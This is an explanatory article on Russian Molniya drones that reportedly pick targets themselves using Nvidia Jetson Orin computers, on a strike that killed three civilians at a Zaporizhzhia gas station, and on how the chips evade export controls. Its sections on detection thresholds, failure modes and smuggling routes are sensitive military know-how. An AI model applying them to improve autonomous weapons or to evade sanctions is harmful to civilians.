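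Serhii Beskrestnov described the idea more loosely in the interview behind Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), saying that a user can tell the drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse that matches a given appearance. Taking the first match is one rule for choosing among several. Software could also take the nearest match or the one it scores highest, and Meduza does not report which rule the Molniya follows.

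### Navigation by camera

Visual navigation finds a drone's position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground, usually satellite or aerial photographs in which every point has known coordinates. Software looks for features that appear in both, such as a bend in a road, and calculates the camera's position from where they appear in its view. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) describes this as a common approach for drones that can't rely on satellite signals. Between matches, software can estimate the drone's movement from how the ground shifts from one frame to the next, which *SWA-PF* (2025) calls visual odometry. Small errors in these estimates add up until a new match corrects them. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone, relied on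 preloaded maps and image recognition to fly without satellite navigation.

Cities make this kind of navigation harder. Deng and Sentis (2026) point out in *AeroMap3D* that a drone's pictures differ from satellite maps in scale and angle, and that the height data often describes bare ground without buildings. A rooftop then seems to be in the wrong place. Poor height data causes the largest errors at low altitude, where a Molniya flies. An error that would be harmless over open fields could put the drone on the wrong side of a building. It could also change what the drone attacks, because people choose the destination but the software searches for targets wherever the drone arrives.

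### How software learns to recognize a tank

Developers begin with many pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labeled it. They feed the pictures to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. The network predicts boxes and labels for each picture, and a training algorithm compares these with the ones people made and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network responds to the shapes, colors and textures that appeared with each label in the training pictures.

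The choice of pictures largely determines what a drone can find, because nobody writes a definition of a propane tank for the network. It learns what a tank contains or who uses it only if the pictures show that. Beskrestnov says Russian networks recognize vehicles, railway infrastructure and warehouses, according to *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*. Ukrainian investigators say code recovered in Zaporizhzhia also showed what kinds of target the drones could recognize.

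In flight, the network produces a list of boxes for each camera frame, each with a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the training examples, but a score of 0.8 rarely means an 80% chance of being right. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that search drone pictures for missing people. On the same set of pictures, the cutoff below which boxes had to be discarded to get the best balance of errors was 0.99 for one detector and 0.45 for another. The right cutoff can also change with the scene. In *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)* (2026), a study of animal surveys from the air, one detector needed a cutoff of 0.05 for densely packed animals but 0.64 to 0.66 for sparser groups.

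### Missed targets and false ones

The cutoff is called the threshold. Someone sets it before the flight, and on a drone without a radio link nobody can change it afterward. Lowering it makes the software keep weaker detections. Some of these will be real tanks in shadow or half behind a wall, and others will be trucks, sheds or water tanks. Raising it removes many of these false matches but also some of the real tanks. Because some false matches score higher than some real tanks, no setting eliminates both false matches and missed tanks.

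*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) measured this trade-off on pictures from mountain searches. Loosening the threshold of a standard detector raised the share of people it found from 45.1% to 53.1%, but almost doubled false detections, from 0.87 to 1.68 per picture.

Different detectors can also fall at opposite ends of this trade-off. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested general-purpose detectors on aerial photographs without first training them on such images. The detector that found the most objects found about 25% of them, and 69% of its detections were wrong. Another was wrong in only 7% of its detections but found just 2% of the objects. Tsourveloudis concluded that the first detector might suit work in which people filter the results, but not fully autonomous use. These figures can't be used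 to estimate the Molniya's error rate, because its developers had an easier problem. They could train their software on aerial pictures of just a few kinds of object.

Whether missed targets or false detections matter more depends on the job. *MMLA* (2025), a study of wildlife drones, notes that software for fixed wildlife cameras is mainly designed to avoid missing animals, because other software examines the pictures later. A drone that steers by its own detections will follow the wrong object if they are wrong. The same is true of an attack drone, with far worse consequences. But a one-way attack drone that finds nothing is usually lost anyway, so an attacker who cares little about hitting the wrong thing has a reason to set the detection threshold low.

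### How false matches add up

A detector that is rarely wrong about a single picture can still be wrong at some point in a flight. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a detector wrongly reports a tank in 1% of the views that contain none, and that a drone examines 200 such views. Suppose also that the views are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through all 200 without a false match is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one false match is

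1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

Even with an error rate of 0.1% per view, the chance would be about 18%.

Real video frames are not independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 200 of them in less than seven seconds, and Venkat and Anjali describe aerial frames taken seconds apart as near-duplicates. A shed that looks like a tank in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so more frames of the same scene add little to the chance of a false match. If the 200 frames show only 20 different scenes, with ten practically identical frames of each, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If all 200 frames were identical, it would be 1%. A drone that searches a small area around a preset destination therefore runs less risk than the 87% suggests, while one that searches varied ground for a long time comes closer to it.

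The similarity between frames also weakens the safeguard of ignoring a detection until it has lasted for several frames. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) proposes this for security cameras, whose fire detectors sometimes react to clouds or steam. In *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025), a drone warns its operator about disturbed animals only after detecting them in three frames in a row. Three frames take a tenth of a second, and the view hardly changes in that time, so three false matches in a row are much more likely than the one in a million that a 1% error rate would give if frames were independent. Waiting removes brief errors, but it does not help if a water tank looks like a propane tank throughout the drone's approach.

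### How recognition fails from the air

An error rate measured under one set of conditions can be badly wrong under another. Most public research on how conditions affect detection uses people, vehicles or whole city scenes instead of fuel tanks. Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured what share of the people in a set of pictures a detector found (its recall), before and after they altered the pictures to imitate darkness, smoke or floods. In *FlyAwareV2*, Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh (2025) trained software on simulated drone pictures to label every pixel as road, building, vehicle and so on. They scored the labels from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect.

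| What changed | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reduced to about 1/22 | People found | 74.5–89.1% | 0% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Clear day to artificial fog | Labeling score | 48.7 | 12.9 | Barbato and colleagues |
| Camera moved from 20 m, slanted, to 80 m, straight down | Labeling score | 48.6 | 10.7 | Barbato and colleagues |
| Artificial flood water over about 39% of the picture | People found | 74.5–79.2% | 32.6–47.2% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
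| One simulated town to another | Labeling score | 33–51 | 3–16 | Barbato and colleagues |

Darkness reduced detection the most. One of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night pictures. Darkness was only part of the problem, because the pictures showed city streets and the detector had been trained on rescue scenes. Extra training on artificially darkened pictures raised the result to 4. Vehicles seem easier to find. In *Bridge* (2026), a standard detector trained on clear drone pictures scored 54.8 out of 100 for finding vehicles in fog and 8.1 in extreme darkness, while the best newer method scored 59.9 and 34.0.

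The gas station strike happened in daylight, so darkness cannot explain why the drone fell short. But bright light can cause other kinds of errors. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added artificial sun glare to one set of pictures, one detector's false detections rose from 33 to 655.

A change of angle matters because the same object can look entirely different from above. A view of the roof is of little use to a detector that has learned to recognize cars partly by their wheels. An attack drone's height and angle change as it descends, so its software has to recognize the target throughout. Training on more varied pictures solves much of this problem. When Barbato and colleagues trained their software on pictures from all three of their test heights, it scored between 40.5 and 42.9 at each one.

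Partly hidden objects are harder to find from any direction. In the ground-level forest pictures used for *SilvaScenes* (2025), for example, recall was 28.5 percentage points lower for trees that were more than three-quarters hidden than for those less than a quarter hidden. From the air, a roof or a fuel station's canopy could hide a tank in the same way.

Unfamiliar places cause both misses and false matches. The table's scores for new towns are somewhat too pessimistic because some towns lacked objects that others contained, but the same problem occurs with real pictures. When Venkat and Anjali applied thresholds set at one location to new locations, a standard detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections as they had aimed for. They also describe an earlier test by Manzini and Murphy of a detector that had found 84% of people in a standard set of pictures. On 18,759 frames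 from a real search for a missing woman, it gave no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labeled bushes and rocks as people.

Poor testing can hide such problems. In a preliminary comparison of thermal images, Venkat and Anjali's own detector found 32.7% of people when the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, but only 12.3% when they came from other recordings. A developer who tests a drone's software on frames from the same flights used to train it will overestimate how well it works.

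Some of these difficulties may have been smaller in Zaporizhzhia. A large propane tank fills more of the picture than a person, doesn't move and has a regular shape. Russian drones had also been flying over the city for a long time, and developers could have trained the software on images from those flights. The research therefore shows how the Molniya's software could fail, but not how often it did.

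### What a correct match leaves out

Even a correct match shows only that part of the picture contains a tank. If the network has no label for people, a person standing beside the tank does not appear in its output. Developers could add such a label and have the drone break off its attack whenever it detects someone, but the search-and-rescue studies suggest that it would miss many people. In Venkat and Anjali's own footage, a motionless person in earth-colored clothes was among a detector's 16 strongest detections in at most 7.5% of the samples. People inside cars or under a canopy may not be visible from the air.

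Vinaykumar and Kamasani call such misses silent because the output is the same whether the street is empty or the software has failed to detect the people in it. The wildlife drone warns its operator when all its detections become unreliable, for example in poor light, but a drone without a radio link can't send such a warning.

Recognizing an object also doesn't establish whether it is a lawful target. A fuel tank that supplies an army depot can look identical to one used to sell gas to drivers. Whether an attack is lawful depends on how people use the tank and on the harm the attack would probably do to civilians at that moment, and better recognition would not supply this information. Konyk (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* that, according to the ministry, AI on Ukrainian mid-range drones can tell real Russian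 equipment from decoys. Even if the AI does this reliably, it is still sorting objects by appearance.

Finally, a box in a flat picture gives the direction of an object but not a safe path to it. A tank may be visible through a gap that is too narrow for the drone, or during a turn that then carries the drone behind a building. To avoid a wall, a drone has to detect it as an obstacle, judge its distance and have enough room to turn. A small airplane needs more room than a quadcopter, which can stop in the air.

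The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had this last problem when it failed to get around the building near the gas station. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), another summary of the Times report, adds that the drone hit a wall and scattered fragments.

The drone may have had no way to avoid obstacles, misjudged its position, or detected the tanks too late to line up with them. Wind or damage could also have pushed it off course. The recognition software did not necessarily make a mistake, since a drone can identify a tank correctly and still hit the wall in front of it.

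According to CNN Brasil, Tetiana Bubynets died in the hospital, and the two men also died later of their injuries. More accurate guidance might not have saved them, because a direct hit on a full propane tank could have injured more people at the station.

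## How did an Nvidia computer end up in a Russian drone?

A drone that recognizes objects without a radio link needs a computer on board. The autonomous Molniyas use one from the Jetson Orin line made by Nvidia, the American company whose processors run much of the world's AI. Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia, but in most other countries almost anyone can buy one from a dealer.

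### A small computer for robots

Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin as a family of seven modules, small circuit boards that customers build into their own machines. It advertises them for robots, computer vision and other uses where a device has to process images itself instead of sending them to a data center. The seven share one basic design and differ mainly in speed, memory and power use. The slowest can perform 34 trillion operations a second, and the fastest 275 trillion.

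The four smaller modules suit a drone best. Each measures 69.6 by 45 mm, smaller than a credit card, and can receive images directly from up to four cameras. They draw between 7 and 40 watts, depending on model and setting. At 25 watts, a module would use about 17 watt-hours, roughly what a smartphone battery holds, during the ordinary Molniya's maximum flight of 40 minutes. Nvidia also supplies trained recognition programs that customers can adapt with their own pictures, which saves a small team much of the early work.

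Nvidia has listed a developer kit, a small Orin module on a board with connectors, at $249, and recommends it to students and hobbyists. Meduza reported that the computers in the Molniyas cost a few hundred dollars, which suggests that they were also among the smaller models. Nvidia's newer Jetson Thor line is faster, but it draws 40 to 130 watts and suits a large robot better than a cheap, single-use airplane.

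### What Nvidia confirmed

After the first reports of a Molniya without an antenna, TechRadar cautioned that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip it carried. In August, the New York Times showed Nvidia photographs of recovered hardware, and the company identified it as a Jetson Orin, according to The Insider. Nvidia denied selling the modules in Russia but acknowledged that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one after the sale. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* quotes a spokesperson who called them "consumer-grade products" and promised "appropriate action" against any customer who broke American export rules.

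This is good evidence about the hardware, because Nvidia knows its own boards and had no commercial reason to want one in a Russian weapon. But the company worked from photographs, so it could not confirm which aircraft a board came from, who had bought the board or what software it had run.

Accounts of the Times report differ on which drone the computer was found in. Gizmodo says it was in the debris of the drone that killed the three civilians, while The Insider says Ukrainian experts found the modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The Insider's version is somewhat more likely because it describes the finds in more detail. Nvidia may therefore have identified the computer used in this type of drone without seeing the one from the gas station.

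Gizmodo also mentions a "Made in China" stamp on the circuit board that held the Nvidia chip. Investigators can't tell from the stamp where a Russian buyer got the board. Nvidia's customers often plug a module into a larger "carrier" board from another company, and Chinese companies make many of these. The V2U's computer had a carrier board from the Chinese company Leetop.

### Other weapons with the same computer

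Ukrainian officials and experts have reported Jetson Orin modules in several other weapons:

- On 9 June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on the V2U, according to Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the agency listed the module as American, alongside an image sensor from Japan and a relay from an Irish company.
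- On 19 June 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov released photographs of a downed Shahed-136 with a Jetson Orin. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, cites a military Telegram channel that identified the drone as an Iranian original rather than a Russian-built copy.
- In mid-2025, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov reported a Jetson Orin in a Shahed version called the MS001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.
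- On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found one in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile, as reported by Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*.

The MS001 and the Shahed-136 from June may be the same version of the drone, since both reports describe a camera, a radio modem and an antenna that resists jamming of satellite navigation. The reports differ on what the computer did. Klochkov called the MS001 a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target itself. The Telegram channel described the module as a homing device for the last part of the flight, and Beskrestnov said that Russian operators could steer the drone by radio from up to 150 km away. Because the module can do either job, finding one in a drone does not prove that the drone chose its own target.

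Russian weapons contained Nvidia computers before the V2U appeared. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes an Nvidia Jetson module of unspecified generation that let the Lancet-3 find and follow objects. Jackson searched Ukraine's public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons and found nine Nvidia entries among 6,377. They cover the Lancet, the V2U, the Shahed, the S-71M and several less familiar drones. He points out that the database does not count how many of each weapon carried the part, so the number of entries is not the number of weapons.

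The S-71M missile is the best evidence that Nvidia computers kept reaching Russia after Western countries restricted their supply. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the missile's module as an Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. Nvidia released that model a year after it ended direct sales to Russia in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, so the module cannot have come from a prewar stockpile.

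Ukraine's database lists the module's manufacturing date as March 2025, according to Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* and The Insider. HotHardware gives October 2025 as the packaging date. The dates may refer to different steps in production, or one may be wrong. Even if the module was made in March 2025, it went from a factory to a wrecked Russian missile in no more than 17 months.

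Sources disagree on how many other foreign parts the missile contained. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) says the missile contained 35 of the electronic components in the August announcement. Levytska's fuller account divides those 35 among several weapons, including a jet-powered Shahed and the Kinzhal missile.

### What the export rules forbid

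Under American export rules, a robotics laboratory in Thailand can generally buy a Jetson Orin, but a Russian drone factory can't lawfully get one from the same dealer. TechSpot writes that the United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022 and has blacklisted hundreds of Russian buyers. HotHardware writes that the rules do not typically bar low-power commercial hardware such as the Jetson, unlike Nvidia's powerful data-center chips. That statement applies to sales outside Russia.

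The rules can also apply after the first sale. *An Nvidia Chip Ended Up in a Russian Missile*, from a personal newsletter (0nlyFacts with Dessy, 2026), describes an American rule on military end use that can require a license when a later owner passes a product to a Russian military buyer. A seller who deliberately ignores signs of such a buyer can count as knowing about the buyer. Whether anyone broke this rule with a particular module depends on who sold it, when, to whom, and what the seller knew. Nobody has published that history for any of the modules in the Molniyas.

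The European Union has its own restrictions on goods with both civilian and military uses, which it extended in its 19th sanctions package, according to Ukrinform's *Russia receives about 60% of critical components for defense industry from China*. NV (2026) reports that customs records examined by the Finnish broadcaster Yle show most Nvidia products shipped to Russia were already under EU or American sanctions when they left. A lack of rules was therefore not the main problem, though some shipments may have been legal.

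### How the goods reach Russia

Yle's investigation, published on 5 December 2026, is the broadest account of the trade. It found that Russian companies have bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) puts the total at $108 million. More than 300 companies in countries including China, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia took part, and most made only one shipment. The total covers all Nvidia products, so the number of Jetsons can't be calculated from it.

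Jackson cites a Reuters report that companies in Hong Kong were already sending Nvidia goods to Russia in 2023, worth about $17.6 million between August and December. The report used customs data from the research group C4ADS. The shipments included the Jetson TX2, an older relative of the Orin. According to TechSpot, smugglers relabel the hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Turkey.

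Some goods pass through the European Union. Yle found that a company near Helsinki had supplied Nvidia chips at least once to a St. Petersburg firm under EU sanctions. The company's head denies breaking the law. A second Finnish company prepared the customs papers for another delivery to the same firm, although the goods were shipped from Turkey. Its owner says the sanctions did not cover those goods.

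Other Finnish investigations show that the first purchase can be ordinary. Finnish Customs suspects a warehouse company in eastern Finland of forwarding electronics to Russia in 2022. Customers had bought the goods from international online stores. Ukrinform's *Finland probing company suspected of selling sanctioned goods to Russia* describes a separate case, worth nearly €2.7 million, in which a company bought processors and other parts in the United States, Europe and China. It resold them to businesses in the EU and Hong Kong, while some went directly across the Finnish border to Russia. Neither case involves the Molniya's computer, but a buyer could get a Jetson Orin in the same way.

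A Russian drone maker can also buy a Chinese computer with the Nvidia module already inside. According to Jackson, Ukrainian intelligence linked two Chinese and two Russian companies to the V2U's parts and assembly. Jackson stresses that this is a lead for investigators, not a conviction. In such a supply chain, Nvidia may know only the computer maker that bought its module, and the computer maker may know only the trading company that bought the computer.

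Russia would have needed few enough computers to hide the shipments easily. The reported launch rate implies that it had launched at most about 700 autonomous Molniyas around Zaporizhzhia by the day of the strike. Computers for 700 drones would have cost about $174,000 at Nvidia's price for the developer kit. The 300 companies that Yle identified shipped goods worth an average of about $360,000 each, so one average supplier could have equipped all those drones. Before packaging, 700 complete developer kits would take up about 116 liters, which is no more than the volume of two large suitcases.

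### Do 60% of the foreign parts come through China?

The Insider repeats a Ukrainian estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China. The estimate dates back to at least 24 September 2024, when Vladyslav Vlasiuk, who advises Ukraine's president on sanctions, gave it to reporters in Brussels, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine says China is key route for foreign tech in Russian weapons* (2024). He said that of the foreign-made components in the usual types of weapons, "about 60% would be coming from China".

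"Coming from" could mean that a Chinese factory made the part or that a Chinese dealer shipped it. The article's wording, "via China", suggests shipping. The difference matters for the Jetson because Ukrainian intelligence treats it as American, even though it may sit on a Chinese board and reach Russia through Hong Kong. Vlasiuk was also counting parts regardless of their value or importance, so a connector worth a few cents would count as much as the computer that recognizes targets.

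In late 2025 Vlasiuk used the same number for China's share of the "critical components and production tools" that the Russian arms industry needs. Ukrinform quotes him as saying that China supplies at least 60% of them, "according to average estimates". That figure includes factory equipment, which is not found in drone wreckage.

He has also described Chinese parts replacing Western ones. In Mind.ua's *Chinese components are increasingly found in russian weapons*, Ukrainian experts report Chinese parts in the Orlan drone's navigation system, which used to be Swiss, and in tank fire controls, which used to contain French parts. If the trend continued after 2024, China's share should have grown. The unchanged 60% looks more like a rule of thumb than a new count.

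China's leading role is better established than the percentage. DW's *How China indirectly supports Russia's war in Ukraine* cites a 2024 CSIS analysis that found nearly all the top exporters of microelectronics to Russia were in China and Hong Kong, with one in Turkey. Hong Kong or mainland China is therefore the most likely route for the Molniya's computer too, though no public record shows that it came that way.

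### Could anyone stop the supply?

TechRadar argues for closer tracking of distributors and resellers, because governments built export controls around large defense contracts rather than small shipments of consumer electronics. According to Vlasiuk, Ukrainian investigators already photograph every part that has a serial number and share what they learn with partner countries. If distributors recorded who bought each serial number, Nvidia could identify a module's first buyer within days of investigators finding it in a wreck.

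The trail may end there if that buyer resold the module. In 2025, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that violated export controls. In its August 2026 statement, quoted by HotHardware, it stressed that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels". Cutting off a distributor does little good if it sold the module lawfully and a later owner resold it illegally. Blacklisting a trading company also does little good if the company has already made its only shipment.

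Dealers could also check customers before selling to them. Checking everyone who buys a $249 kit would be expensive and would mostly inconvenience students, so it makes more sense to focus on large orders. But a legitimate robotics startup may also need several hundred modules, and a smuggler can split an order among several dealers. Such checks would probably catch careless smugglers and make the modules more expensive for the rest.

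Nvidia could also add a technical lock that requires each module to contact a server before it works, or that shuts the module down when it detects that it is in Russia. But many robots operate without an internet connection, and the autonomous Molniya has no link at all in flight. A buyer could activate the module in Hong Kong and then ship it to Russia. Regular checks would make this harder, but they could also disable a farm robot that has been out of coverage for a week. A location lock would need position data from a source such as a satellite receiver, which a drone maker can leave out. Locks on new products would not affect the Orins already on the second-hand market.

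Even a complete cutoff would leave Russia with other chips. Nvidia's older Xavier NX performs up to 21 trillion operations a second and can run modern neural networks, according to the company. Russian developers could also turn to Chinese processors, as other parts of the Russian arms industry have done. They would have to adapt their software and might have to accept slower or less accurate recognition. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia still cannot fully replace advanced foreign parts with its own, but a Chinese part would work. In a statement published by the President of Ukraine, Vlasiuk counted the forced switch to Chinese parts as a success for sanctions but acknowledged that the number of Russian missiles and drones kept growing.

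Controls would matter more if Russia tried to put an Nvidia computer in every Molniya. Beskrestnov's figure of 30,000 Molniyas shot down a month is probably too high, but computers for that many drones, at $249 each, would cost about $7.5 million a month, or $90 million a year. Yle traced only slightly more than $90 million of Nvidia goods of all kinds since 2022. Smuggling that many computers would take large, regular suppliers, which would be easier for customs officers and Nvidia to find than a company that sends one parcel and disappears.

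## How strong is the evidence that the drone chose its own target?

Nvidia identified the Jetson Orin, but that doesn't show what the computer was doing aboard the drone at the gas station. The public evidence about its role comes mostly from what Ukrainian officials and investigators told The New York Times about wreckage and data that few outsiders have seen.

### Who examined the drones

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the newspaper cited Ukrainian air defense commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) names two of the people involved: Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defenses, and Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute. Kushnikov described the drone as a preprogrammed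 tool that had learned in simulation to hunt specific objects.

Ukrainian officers noticed that the drones had Nvidia modules and no antennas, and suspected that they were flying autonomously. *Дрон із системою штучного інтелекту самостійно обрав ціль*, published by the Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA (2026), reports that a later investigation confirmed this. The suspicion came before the investigators read the data on the modules, which could have proved it wrong. That somewhat strengthens their finding, but they were already looking for signs of autonomy when they read the data.

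Meduza reports that officials showed the Times's reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and that the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each. According to Meduza, the article does not show the remains of the fatal drone. Shevchuk (2026), in *Миникомпьютер американской Nvidia обнаружили в российских дронах с ИИ*, summarizes a companion Times article in which Ukraine's domestic intelligence service showed the reporters two guidance systems with damaged but recognizable Jetson parts. These probably came from the same two drones. A reporter can see a circuit board and notice that an antenna is missing, but can't tell by looking what the software did in flight. None of the accounts mentions anyone who checked the code for the newspaper independently of Ukraine.

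The article also quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency story. That is a more modest claim than that a particular drone chose its target. Her CSIS study had used similar reasoning to reach its "likely" verdict on the V2U, but it relied on Ukrainian technical analysis of the drones, so her agreement adds an informed judgment but little new physical evidence.

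Everyone known to have handled the wreckage is on Ukraine's side in the war, and Ukraine has an interest in tighter controls on chips and in making Russian weapons look as alarming as possible. Ukrainian claims about AI in Russian drones have also gone beyond the evidence before. When reports of an AI-equipped Shahed spread, the Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso pointed out that the drones were known to have cameras and 4G modems, neither of which is AI.

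But Ukrainian claims about autonomous Molniyas predate the strike on the gas station, so they were not invented to explain the deaths. Levytska published Serhii Beskrestnov's photograph of an autonomous Molniya three days before the strike. The interceptions took place earlier, in late June, and sUAS News attributes its account of them to four Ukrainian formations: a police force, an anti-aircraft regiment, a National Guard brigade and a transport security brigade. They may all have been repeating the same technical assessment, but that assessment also predated the strike.

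### What each finding shows

| Finding | Which drones it concerns | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Several recovered Molniyas, in some accounts including the fatal one | A pilot using an ordinary radio link | Preset coordinates, fiber, or a hidden antenna |
| No radio signals | The group of about six that included the fatal drone | Live video sent to a pilot on the usual frequencies | Preset coordinates, fiber, or a link the detectors missed |
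| Camera and Jetson Orin | Several recovered Molniyas, in some accounts including the fatal one | An autopilot too simple to process images | Whether the computer navigated, tracked or selected |
| Stored terrain images | Unexploded drones, possibly also the fatal one | A drone with no means of visual navigation | How the drone chose what to hit |
| Code listing types of target | Unexploded drones, possibly also the fatal one | A camera meant only for navigation | Whether the software selected anything on 6 July |

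The missing antenna is much better evidence in an intact drone than in one that exploded, because an explosion can easily destroy an antenna or throw it across a street. In an intact drone, investigators can also look for the cable, connector and radio. Some of the drones failed to explode, so Ukraine probably had good examples to inspect. The day after the strike, Beskrestnov told NV that these drones also had no control channels or satellite navigation.

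The radio silence is the only finding about the fatal drone in flight. Ukrainian air defense officials reported it, and the accounts don't describe the receivers they used or mention any recordings. A drone can receive commands without transmitting, but its pilot would then have no video to steer by.

Officials also had to link the drone at the gas station to the silent group, and none of the accounts explains how they did so. It may have been simple if they were tracking the group when it reached the city, but authorities counted hundreds of drone strikes in the region that day.

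A camera and a computer don't by themselves show that a drone chose its own target. The reconnaissance Molniya that ArmyInform described had both, yet it sent its video to people and took commands from them through a Starlink satellite terminal. The evidence for the autonomous Molniya is stronger because it had a capable computer and no apparent way to communicate with a pilot.

The stored terrain images show how the drone could find its way without satellite signals. Meduza, Tom's Hardware and dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizia* all describe images that someone had loaded beforehand. The Norwegian outlet Tu.no instead describes pictures and mapping that the drone had produced along the way, which is probably a misunderstanding. If Tu.no were right, investigators might have a partial record of a flight, perhaps even of what the software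 detected.

The code is the only finding that deals directly with the choice of target. Without it, the other findings would show only that the drone flew itself to a place and exploded there. The code shows what the drone's computer could do. Investigators would need a log to show what it did on this flight, and none of the accounts mentions one, so DroneXL overstates the evidence when it calls the code "proof of what the hardware was doing".

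It would also help to know how the experts read the list of targets. If the developers stored the labels as plain words, anyone who opened the file could read "propane tank". If the labels were only numbers, the experts would have had to work out what each number meant by running the network on test pictures, which leaves more room for error.

### Whose code was it?

Accounts of the Times report differ on which drone's computer the experts read. Meduza refers to the module in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean the fatal drone or any of the others. Tom's Hardware says investigators read modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Tu.no says the data came from drones that did not explode when they hit the ground, which would exclude the fatal drone.

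These accounts are consistent if another drone in the group of six came down on 6 July without exploding. Investigators could then have read that drone's software, and Tom's Hardware could fairly call its computer a module from this attack. This is the most likely explanation, since an explosion that kills three people may not leave much of a small onboard computer.

The six drones may not all have had the same software, though it seems reasonable to assume that drones launched together would. This was apparently a test, and engineers often compare versions in tests. Some of the six could have carried different recognition software, or flown with it switched off to check the navigation alone. According to Shevchuk's account, the investigators concluded that the drones Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia from May to July left the decision to strike entirely to the computer. Nobody has said how many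 modules that sweeping conclusion is based on.

### Could something else explain the findings?

The easiest alternative to test is that a pilot steered the drone through a fiber-optic cable. A cable would explain both the missing antenna and the lack of radio signals, and distance may not rule it out, because the city is only about 14 km from the front. But investigators who had intact drones are unlikely to have missed the spool or the glass fiber. Euromaidan Press's reporting also suggests that fiber-optic Molniyas were still rare in July.

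A mobile-network link is a little harder to rule out, because early V2Us had one. Its antenna can be small enough to fit inside the body, and in a city its signals would mix with ordinary phone traffic, so a detector built to find drone video might miss them. But the drone would still need a modem, and no account mentions one. Investigators who could read the computer's files would probably also have found the modem's software. A Starlink link is easier to rule out, because the terminal is too big to miss.

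Russia has also used relays to extend the reach of piloted Molniyas. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reports that Beskrestnov wrote in July that Gerbera drones were helping to control Molniyas. A Molniya flown through a relay still needs an antenna, and it has to transmit for the pilot to see anything. A Molniya with the last-mile guidance that www1.ru described in May also needs an antenna and has to transmit, because a pilot must pick the target before the link drops.

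Preset coordinates are a much better rival explanation. A planner could have marked a point at the gas station, and the drone could have flown there by comparing the ground with stored images. This would require a camera, a fairly powerful computer and pictures of the terrain, all of which investigators reported finding, but no pilot, antenna or radio signal. Visual navigation takes a lot of computing power, and the Jetson is well suited to it. DroneXL's argument that a drone flying to preset coordinates "would have no use for a Jetson" therefore applies to a drone that relies on satellite navigation, but not to one that navigates visually.

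A pilot with a clear picture would probably have steered around the apartment building, so the crash fits a drone flying by itself somewhat better. But it doesn't help establish whether the drone chose its own target, because a drone flying to a fixed point could have hit the same wall as one that had recognized a tank behind it.

Preset coordinates also seem the natural choice for gas stations, which don't move. Russia might still add recognition because visual navigation can be off by enough to miss a fuel tank, and software that finds the tank in the picture can correct the last part of the flight. Fixed objects at known addresses are also convenient for testing, because engineers can spot the system's mistakes more easily when they know where the target is. Minaiev told the Times that the Russians were looking for such mistakes in order to fix them.

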